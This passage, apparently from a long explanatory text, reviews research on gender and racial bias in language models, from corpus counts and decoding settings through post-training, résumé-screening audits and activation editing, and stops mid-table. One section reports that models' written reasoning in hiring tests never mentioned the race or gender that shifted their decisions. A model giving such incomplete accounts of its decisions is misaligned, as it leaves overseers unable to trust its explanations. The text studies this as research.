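In the invented corpus, half of the pronouns are "she". The PMI of "nurse" and "she" is log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.68, and the PMI of "nurse" and "he" is −1.32. The difference is 2, so "nurse" multiplies the odds of "she" by four. Such counts only roughly reflect what sentences mean. For example, "The engineer thanked the nurse because she had helped" adds a "she" to the counts for both occupations, even though "she" refers to the nurse.

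### Text, world and model

Suppose 25% of real engineers are women, but the corpus uses "she" for engineers 40% of the time. A model that gives "she" a probability of 40% after "engineer" copies the corpus, while one that gives it 25% exaggerates the corpus's lean towards men but matches the world. Exaggeration and accuracy therefore have to be tested separately, by comparing the model's probability for each occupation with both the frequency in the corpus and the real share of women.

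Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, collected all three for 220 occupations. Their corpus was Dolma, about three trillion tokens of mostly English text used to train the open model OLMo 7B. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that named the occupation. They then gave the pretrained model 23 openings per occupation, such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", and checked whether it continued with female or male words.

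Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words in the pretraining corpus Dolma, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%. Women's share was generally lower in the corpus than in US labour statistics, and lower still in the pretrained model's output, by an average of 8.5 percentage points. The drop from corpus to output was largest in farming, fishing and forestry, at 15.7 points, and cleaning was the only sector where women's share rose. Across occupations, women's share in the corpus correlated strongly with their share in the pretrained model's output, but only moderately to weakly with their share in the output of two instruction-tuned versions, whose output mentioned women more often than the corpus did.

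Some of the 8.5-point drop could come from how the researchers measured it. They counted individual words in the corpus, but in the output they counted whole responses and discarded any that mentioned both genders. Suppose each response mentions two people, each with an independent 40% chance of being a woman. Both are women in 16% of responses and both are men in 36%. Among the responses that remain, women's share is 16 / 52, or 31%, even though the model reproduced the 40% exactly. The openings may also differ from the typical sentence about a carpenter in Dolma. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) points out more generally that using training data as the reference can itself create apparent amplification.

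Pretraining text can differ from the world because of what people choose to write about. Thaler and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Developers also filter the text before training. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested seven filters meant to remove harmful content from web pages and found a systematic negative effect on women.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, by having it write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left out. For nearly all of the 84 occupations, the pretrained version made the worker a woman more often than US labour statistics would suggest. Carpenters and mechanics were still very likely to be men. A model can therefore overrepresent women on average while still following stereotypes about which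 jobs men are more likely to hold. The study did not count genders in the pretraining corpus, so the overrepresentation could come from different training text or a different style of prompt.

### Choosing the most likely token

A model that matches the statistics of its corpus perfectly can still produce text that is more skewed than the corpus. After "The engineer said that", the model in the example gives "he" a probability of 60%. If the software uses *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token, it writes "he" every time, and a 60/40 split becomes 100/0. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with sampling, which picks each token in proportion to its probability.

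Many systems use a setting between these two. They divide the logits by a number called the *temperature*, T, before applying softmax. With only two options, this gives

P("he") = 0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

| Temperature | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Close to 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

Another common setting, *top-p sampling*, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 90%. It doesn't change a 60/40 split but turns a 95/5 split into 100/0, so when a stereotype is strong, it removes the cases that go against it.

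A yes/no decision usually works like greedy decoding. If a model gives everyone with a certain profile a 40% chance of being qualified, and the employer always takes the more likely answer, the employer rejects all of them. The same association can have a proportional effect on sampled text and an all-or-nothing effect on decisions. This is the reverse of the threshold effect, in which a shift in the margin changes the text but doesn't change any decision.

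Greedy decoding cannot explain the drop that Thaler and colleagues found, because all four of their settings used sampling. The choice of setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. Training itself may contribute to the drop. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), most of the small GPT models trained from scratch put more probability on likely tokens than the distribution they were supposed to learn, but those with the least training data spread probability too widely. The models had about six million parameters, so the result may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

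### When the associations appear

Some developers publish copies of a model saved during training, called *checkpoints*, which let researchers see when a bias appears. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints. They used two sets of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, in which one sentence of each pair fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. They measured association bias as the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

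In OLMo 2 1B, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 58% after 130,000 steps (6.8% of pretraining). It rose only to 60% over the rest of pretraining. The stereotypes appeared at about the same time as basic language ability, as one would expect if the model learns both from word frequencies.

Yahia and colleagues also compared the model's preferences with pointwise mutual information (PMI) in samples of its training text, counting words as appearing together if they were within 40 words of each other. They controlled for word frequency and sentence length. They found no positive correlation before training, but from training step 2,000 onwards the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more when its words appeared together more often in the corpus. The same was true of Pythia 1B, from another family of open models.

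In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) found a bias that appeared much later. They tested Pythia models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention people in two occupations and use a pronoun that clearly refers to one of them. In one prompt, they asked for the gender of the person the pronoun referred to, and in another, the gender of the other person, for whom the right answer was "not specified".

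Until about training step 80,000 of 143,000, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did about equally well whether the correct answer was "male" or "female". After that, it became more accurate and more confident when the answer was "male", and a gap opened. The researchers measured this gap by how far the model's probabilities were from the correct answer. A simpler measure that counted only the model's top choice showed almost no change at that point. It misses growing confidence because it treats a top choice the same whether the model gives it a probability of 34% or 95%.

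Stopping at about step 80,000 would have reduced the gap from 0.73 to 0.05, which the researchers describe as a 92.5% increase in fairness. It would also have lowered accuracy by 1.7% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. When the sentence did not specify a gender, the 6.9-billion-parameter model put more probability on "male" and "female", especially "male", than the 160-million-parameter model did. Two sizes are not enough to establish that larger models generally assign a gender more often when the text doesn't give one.

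The early and late results are compatible because they come from different tasks. Preferring one sentence over another requires only word associations, while Patel and colleagues' prompts require the model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. A model may learn an association early and only later become able to use it in a task. Early stopping therefore looks less promising than the 92.5% figure suggests. It would have left most of the association bias in OLMo 2 1B, and Patel and colleagues say that it works around bias instead of truly mitigating it. They also tested only gender bias, and the best stopping point for gender might be a bad one for race or religion.

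### Changing the training text

A correlation between a model's bias and corpus counts doesn't prove that the counts cause the bias. Words that often appear together also tend to appear in similar contexts, and the model could be learning from those contexts instead. A better test is to change the training text, retrain the model and measure how the bias changes.

Two models can score differently on such tests by chance, even when they learn from the same text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. The physical appearance category has only 72 pairs, so just 14 pairs account for its whole range.

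The researchers then compared 25 models of about one billion parameters, each trained on a different mix of text. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. These changes are no larger than the spread between the ten Pythia models, so some of them may be due to chance. Removing a whole source also changes many things at once, including topics, style and the frequency of thousands of words.

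In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 7B and found WinoBias sentences that the models handled correctly only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. In the next batch of training text, they looked for documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences and swapped the stereotyped pronouns for the opposite gender. They then continued training from each checkpoint twice, once on the edited batch and once on the original for comparison, with everything else in the same order.

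Training on the edited text reduced the bias in both models, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations. This is good evidence that co-occurrence is a cause, and it supports the findings of an earlier experiment in which researchers swapped pronouns late in Pythia's pretraining. However, Nadkarni and colleagues edited the text for only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, and tested the models immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade with further training on ordinary text.

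Co-occurrence is probably not the only cause. In a parallel experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents in which, for example, "Paris" and "France" appeared together. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than if they had always guessed the most common answer. They stopped learning the facts completely only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either term. The models may have relied on earlier text or on indirect links between documents, and they could learn a stereotype in the same way even after its most obvious source was edited.

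Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*) trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words to test the effect of changing the whole corpus. Each run took about 30 hours of GPU time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older language model with a similar design. In the original corpus, male terms were twice as common as female ones. The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which made the corpus 59% larger. Bias on the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs benchmarks fell clearly. It fell only a little when they instead duplicated the same number of random sentences, so most of the reduction came from balancing the genders rather than from repeating text.

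Trhlik and colleagues ran a similar test on toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.4% of the corpus. Deleting these sentences reduced bias significantly, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect. Having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences politely reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have added Llama's own biases to the corpus. Another possibility is that the polite versions still expressed the same stereotypes.

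These small models fill in missing words instead of writing text from left to right, and they are too weak for realistic tasks such as screening résumés. Trhlik and colleagues could therefore measure only association bias. They recommend testing any promising edit on larger models.

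## How post-training changes the size and direction of bias

Pretraining gives a model its associations, but employers mostly use instruction-tuned models, which have also gone through post-training. Several recent audits found that these models slightly favour women and Black candidates. If the associations in web text carried straight over into decisions, the models should instead disadvantage the groups that web text stereotypes.

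### A hiring test before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave the same hiring task to 20 instruction-tuned models and nine pretrained ones. They matched ten of the instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions, so a difference within a pair reflects post-training, which they call alignment.

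The study covers 177 occupations, which make up nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates with randomly drawn education, work experience, grades and skills. Each candidate's résumé came in eight versions, one for every combination of gender (male or female), race (White or Black) and disability (reported or not). A block of personal information near the top stated all three. For each choice, a model read two résumés from different candidates, in random order, and answered "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 choices.

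Unlike the candidates in a matched-pair test, these candidates differ in their qualifications as well as their group. A regression separates the two:

log [P(select i) / P(select j)] = β₁ΔFemale + β₂ΔBlack + β₃ΔDisabled + δ · ΔQualifications + λΔPosition

Each Δ is the difference between candidates *i* and *j*. The coefficient β₁ is how much being a woman adds to the log odds of selection when the two candidates have the same qualifications and position in the prompt.

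Across the 20 instruction-tuned models, the coefficients were 0.119 for women, 0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. Raising *e* to the power of each coefficient gives the odds, which show that the models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Each choice was between two people, so the woman won about 53 times out of 100 and the man 47. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but the direction of the disability effect varied between models.

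Wang and colleagues compared their results with a meta-analysis of 169 field experiments on human employers, who behaved differently. Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, disabled applicants received 41% fewer, and women received 4% more. The comparison is loose, since an employer can call back both applicants and the model had to reject one. The human results also vary a good deal, and the racial gap was only about 9% in a large experiment at Fortune 500 companies.

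### Group weight and qualification weight

In the ten matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. But it also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. The pretrained models had barely responded to qualifications. The regression explained essentially none of their choices, whereas its pseudo-R² for the instruction-tuned models was 0.29.

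Differences in units don't affect these percentages, because all the coefficients come from the same regression and are in log odds, and a percentage change is the same whether education is in years or months. However, the coefficients also depend on how random the choices are. Suppose a pretrained model weighs candidates exactly as its instruction-tuned version does, but often fails to follow the instructions and answers arbitrarily. All its coefficients, including those for gender and race, would be closer to zero. Post-training that only removed the randomness would multiply them all by roughly the same factor, much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 multiplies every difference between logits by four.

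To find out whether group membership gained importance relative to qualifications, one can compare the factors by which the coefficients grew.

| Candidate's characteristic | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.0255 | 0.1263 | 5.0 times |
| Black | 0.0187 | 0.0960 | 5.1 times |
| Disabled | −0.0345 | −0.0871 | 2.5 times |
| One more year of education | 0.0214 | 0.0967 | 4.5 times |
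| One more year of work experience | 0.0938 | 0.3994 | 4.3 times |
| General skills (one standard deviation) | 0.0741 | 0.3041 | 4.1 times |
| Grades (one standard deviation) | 0.1422 | 0.4964 | 3.5 times |
| Technology skills | 0.0881 | 0.2953 | 3.4 times |

The weight on being female, relative to qualifications, was 10% to 48% higher in the instruction-tuned models than in the pretrained ones, depending on the qualification. The weight on being Black was 14% to 53% higher, while the weight on disability was 25% to 44% smaller. Being a woman had the same effect as 3.3 extra months of work experience in the pretrained models and 3.8 in the instruction-tuned ones. For being Black, the figure rose from 2.4 months to 2.9. Being disabled had the same effect as 4.4 fewer months of experience in the pretrained models and 2.6 fewer in the instruction-tuned ones.

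The modest increases for women and Black candidates could be due to chance, given the standard errors of the pretrained coefficients. The standard error for women is 0.0044, or 17% of the coefficient, and the standard error for Black candidates is 24% of the coefficient. The fall for disability is clearer when measured against most of the qualifications, but not against technology skills.

Most of the fivefold increase seems to come from models responding more strongly to everything in the prompt, so the figures of 396% and 413% are poor evidence that post-training taught the models a new preference of that size. The gap is still harmful. An employer who switched from a pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version would go from selecting the woman in 50.6% of otherwise equal pairs to selecting her in 53.2%, and it doesn't help a rejected man that the model also gives more weight to grades.

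The group effects also depend on how much a résumé reveals. When candidates had no work experience, and therefore no general skills on their résumés, the instruction-tuned models in the matched pairs favored women and Black people only about half as much and penalized disability nearly twice as much. Economists call a similar pattern in human employers *statistical discrimination*. An employer who lacks information about an applicant relies on beliefs about the applicant's group.

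### Why disability might differ

To find the source of the difference, Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. They took the 110,295 safety examples from its 2.15 million fine-tuning demonstrations and had other language models classify them under three increasingly strict definitions.

Disability was covered least on all three measures. It appeared in 4.6% of the safety examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples about how people perceive or treat the group were 22% rarer for disability than for gender and 33% rarer than for race. Examples that argued for the group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

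This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Having fewer examples would more easily explain a smaller advantage for disabled candidates than a larger penalty. The pretrained models also already penalized disabled candidates. If post-training had multiplied that penalty by 3.9, the average growth of the qualification weights, the coefficient would have reached about −0.135 rather than −0.087, so post-training may have offset part of the penalty. The amount of data also doesn't predict the order of the other two groups. Race had more examples about treatment than gender did, but post-training raised the coefficient for women more. A direct test would add examples about disability, repeat the post-training and measure the penalty again.

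The researchers also measured the change inside the models. They started with two candidates who were both male, White and non-disabled, then changed one label on the first candidate, for example to "disabled". At each layer, they measured how far this shifted the last token's activation towards the answer "1" rather than "2". They averaged the shift over 1,770 pairs of candidates and subtracted the pretrained model's average from the instruction-tuned model's.

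In Olmo 3 32B, the shifts were near zero in the early layers and diverged in the later ones. At the final layer, the shift was +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive, at +0.049, so the shift against disabled candidates appears only in some layers. If the instruction-tuned model produces larger differences between logits in general, that would also enlarge all of these shifts.

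Association bias changes much less in post-training than hiring decisions do. Yahia and colleagues measured how much more probability three small models gave to stereotyped sentences than to the opposite ones, comparing the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each model. For stereotypes about professions, this difference rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 1B and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2 1B. For race, it fell slightly in all three.

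They then added random noise to the word that named the group, which weakened the preference. Next, they restored single activations to see which ones brought it back. Activations copied from the other version of the model worked about as well as the model's own, which suggests that post-training had left the associations in place.

The two findings can both be right. A pretrained model can compare the probabilities of two sentences without following instructions, so post-training has little randomness to remove. Post-training may also change how a model responds when asked to judge a person without changing its word associations. Steering experiments likewise suggest that post-training can suppress a bias without removing it. Model size could also contribute to the difference, because Yahia and colleagues' models were smaller than any that Wang and colleagues tested.

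### Why audits disagree about who is favoured

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), one of the best-known audits, found bias in the opposite direction. It tested three *embedding models*, which turn a whole document into one list of numbers. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 real résumés and selected the 10% whose embeddings were closest to that of each job description. Across 27 tests, one for each model and occupation, White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% and men's names in 51.9%. When the candidates were White men and Black men, the White men had an advantage in every test.

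The 85.1% is a share of tests, not the size of the gap, so it can't be compared directly with the 13% and 8% in Wang and colleagues' study. It also depends on how common the names were. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in web text as the Black men's names. When they repeated the tests with equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in only 22.2%. The original tests are closer to what real applicants would face, because White names are more common in the United States, but the repeat suggests that the models responded partly to how common a name was, not only to the race it signals.

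For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with White men with similar qualifications, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than White men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The researchers later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) that all five models scored women higher and that most scored Black men lower than White men.

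*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* audited models using yes/no decisions instead of scores. GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

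| Audit | Models | Task | Group signal | Favoured candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Name | White people and men; mostly Black people when names are equally common |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score one résumé | Name | Women over White men, and White men over Black men |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | GPT-3.5 | Answer yes or no for one candidate | Name | White people and men |
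| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | 13 later models | Answer yes or no for one candidate | Name | Black people and women, or no significant gap |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 instruction-tuned models | Choose between two candidates | Stated directly | Women, Black people and non-disabled people |

Post-training is the best-supported explanation for the direction of bias in recent chat models, because the matched pairs hold the pretrained model fixed. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues reached a similar view in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which used real applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they report that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suspect that efforts to correct bias in post-training are responsible. The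 trend over time in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* fits this explanation but supports it less than it seems to, because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, and later models also differ in size and pretraining text.

Yet post-training cannot explain why GPT-3.5 favoured men in one audit and women in another. Both audits compared applications that were similar except for the names, but they differed in the task, résumé format and prompt wording, and may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. Because of the threshold effect, a group's average score can also rise while fewer of its members pass a cutoff. Whatever the exact reason, each finding applies only to GPT-3.5 with the prompt used in that audit.

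Results may also depend on how an audit signals group membership. A name only suggests race, while Wang and colleagues' résumés stated it, and an explicit statement may prompt a model to apply what it learned in post-training about equal treatment. This could explain why An and colleagues found a penalty specific to Black men, while Wang and colleagues found no significant interaction between race and gender. Industry may matter too. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare.

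Embedding models differ from chat models in several ways at once. The three embedding models Wilson and Caliskan studied all descend from the pretrained Mistral 7B, and their developers fine-tuned them mainly to place related documents close together. They may therefore have had less training than chat models in how to judge people fairly, and ranking by similarity doesn't require such a judgement. Group information is available to models of this kind. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) found substantial gender information in all nine embedding models it tested, and deleting gendered words did not fully remove it.

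GritLM, one of the models Wilson and Caliskan tested, can produce both embeddings and text. Researchers could have it rank résumés by their similarity to a job description, then ask it to choose between the same résumés. If the preferred group changed, the task would be the cause, because the model's parameters would be identical.

### Explicit and implicit bias

A model can also give different results on explicit and implicit tests of bias. In an *explicit* test, researchers ask the model directly about a group, for example whether it agrees with a stereotype. In an *implicit* test, they give the model a task in which a stereotype could affect the answer, without asking about the stereotype.

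In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgements about the writer, without mentioning race. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to writers of African American English, and more often convicted them or sentenced them to death in hypothetical trials. But when asked directly about Black people, the newer models in the study gave mostly positive descriptions. The newest, GPT-4, is now several generations old. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reported a similar bias in German.

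Bai and colleagues, in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), adapted a psychological test of word associations to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one version, the model reads a shuffled list of words about careers and families and writes either "Ben" or "Julia" after each. The score is

bias = (share of career words paired with Ben) + (share of family words paired with Julia) − 1

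The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no association. A model that pairs 80% of the career words with Ben and 70% of the family words with Julia scores 0.5. Most of the models that Bai and colleagues tested showed little bias on explicit questions but clear bias on this test, a result later published in *PNAS*. The test only measures how a model sorts words, so a model that follows the stereotype there might still treat Ben and Julia alike when they apply for a job.

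Researchers have since repeated the word association test on somewhat newer models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. None showed bias when asked explicitly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models differ in whether they show such associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers reduces some of these associations. All three studies predate the strongest models of autumn 2026.

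Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on post-training in *Aligned but Blind*. They gave the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B matched prompts about the words "black" and "white". In the explicit prompts, the model had to say how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, it had to pair the words itself. Post-training cut the rate of explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised the rate of implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no preference.

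Sun and colleagues argue that the instruction-tuned model interprets "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts as colours, so it doesn't apply whatever it learned about avoiding racial bias. To test this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for these words into a prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The instruction-tuned version favoured colour, while the pretrained version slightly favoured race. They then replaced the activations in the implicit prompts with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white". Implicit bias in the instruction-tuned version fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in the early layers.

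The experiment supports their explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the 91.4% is about race, because English links the colour black with guilt and negativity in many phrases unrelated to people. The pretrained model's 49.6% on the explicit prompts may also reflect guessing, and some of the rise in implicit bias could come from more consistent answers. The log odds increase about fourfold between 64.1% and 91.4%, similar to the growth of the qualification weights in the hiring study.

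When Sun and colleagues replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the instruction-tuned model's implicit bias was 38.5%. A score below 50% means the model linked the negative words more often with the White names. This is consistent with the hiring audits in which recent models favour Black candidates.

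## How models infer a person's group, and what happens when that signal is removed

Some employers delete names from applications so that nobody can judge candidates by their apparent race or gender. Language models can often infer both from what is left. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés without names, written for 100 real job descriptions from Singapore.

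Each résumé came in one neutral version and 40 versions with an added section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each added section suggested one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders. For example, Mandarin and Hokkien suggested a Chinese candidate, and baking pastries suggested a woman. Work history and qualifications stayed the same for each job.

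When the researchers asked models to identify the candidate's group, F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, adding languages alone raised the ethnicity score from 0.130 to about 0.97. Languages made no difference to its gender score, which rose from 0.474 to 0.774 with activities, then to 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. The researchers always added the categories in this order, so hobbies might have looked more informative if they had come first. Human volunteers also identified the groups almost perfectly, but the researchers had deliberately chosen stereotypical markers, and ordinary résumés would usually give weaker clues.

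The markers also affected hiring outcomes. In one test, a model chose between a résumé with markers and its neutral version. On average across models, the gap in win rate between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6.5 percentage points. In another test, models scored each résumé separately, and the corresponding gap in the share of jobs where a group reached the top score was 6.3 points. Chinese men most often ranked first. Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring test. The preference for women and minority candidates in many recent American-style audits therefore doesn't hold for every country and every kind of signal.

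Some markers could also indicate a person's skills. A recruiter might reasonably value a robotics club, for instance. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a test in which only the stated language differed, and the Chinese version still won most often in all four models. None of the jobs required a particular language, but a model might still treat Mandarin as useful in a country where most people are Chinese.

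The researchers ran every test with and without asking the model for a short rationale before its answer. With the rationale, the average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in the scoring test. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and neither change was significantly more common. Asking for a rationale therefore doesn't reliably reduce bias, but the evidence that it increases bias is weak.

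### From a clue to a decision

A model that can name a candidate's ethnicity when asked may not infer it while screening résumés. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to look for such inferences. They trained the probes on introductions in which users stated their age, gender, race or social class, then applied them to simulated conversations in which users only asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits.

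All three models in the study formed impressions of users, particularly of their gender and race, from stereotypical topics. Sometimes the topics outweighed what the user had said. Gemma 2 9B, for example, inferred that a man was a woman after he discussed clothing design. However, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" before they read the activations. This prompts the model to make the inference, so the results show that the information is available, but not that the model would have used it without the added sentence.

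For a clue to change a decision, later layers have to use it. Suppose that changing a name or a hobby changes the activation at the final token by Δh, a list of numbers. If the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, the margin between "Yes" and "No" changes by

Δm ≈ w · Δh

where w records how sensitive the margin is to each number in the activation. The dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. If Δh = (6, 4) and w = (0.1, 0.1), the margin rises by 1. If w = (0.2, −0.3), it doesn't change at all, even though the activation still reveals the person's group just as clearly. A demographic direction can therefore exist in a model without affecting a particular decision.

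Demographics may also affect a model's decisions indirectly, by changing what else it infers about the person. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that a user's stated demographics can shift a model's internal representation of the user's expertise, and that steering this representation changes hiring rates.

### Gaps that return in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, traced a gap in models' decisions to a signal of the person's group by removing that signal. To do this, they first needed a setting in which models were biased. They gave models 111 real résumés for IT jobs with the names and pronouns changed, along with one of four instructions against discrimination. With a simple prompt, these instructions nearly eliminated the gaps.

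The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, despite the same instructions against discrimination. The racial gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. With the description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and they remained about as large after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity.

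The threshold effect could explain part of this. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. The realistic prompt may have put more candidates near the cutoff, exposing an internal shift that was already present with the simple prompt. Comparing the models' margins under both prompts would show whether the shift itself grew.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In the tests with significant gaps, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and found no mention of race or gender there either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. Across six models and three tasks, all 22 gender biases it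 detected favoured women, and all 21 race or ethnicity biases favoured minority groups.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models while they ran. They found the demographic directions using a separate, synthetic set of decision prompts written by a language model for Tamkin and colleagues' earlier study. For each layer, the procedure has four steps:

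1. Average the activations over all tokens in the prompts about each of two groups, such as Black and White applicants. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation σ: d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001). The small constant prevents division by zero. Then scale d to a length of 1, which gives the direction u = d / ‖d‖.
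3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. While the model runs, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The division in the second step is a simple form of *whitening*. Without it, the numbers that vary most for reasons unrelated to the group could dominate the direction. The researchers calculated one direction for race and one for gender, and subtracted the corrections for both at every token and every layer.

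They moved activations to the midpoint because setting the position to zero could take the activations far outside their normal range. In early trials, this simpler edit left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Whitening also reduced the damage to those models' general abilities.

To see how the edit works, suppose an activation has only two numbers instead of thousands. The average is (8, 5) for Black applicants and (2, 1) for White applicants, and the standard deviations of the two numbers are 2 and 1. The averages differ by (6, 4). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The group averages are at positions 8.8 and 2.0 along this direction, and the midpoint is 5.4.

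Suppose we give a model the same résumé under two names, and its later layers turn an activation (x, y) into a margin of 0.1x + 0.1y − 1.

| | Typically Black name | Typically White name |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (9, 5) | (3, 1) |
| Position along u | 9.4 | 2.6 |
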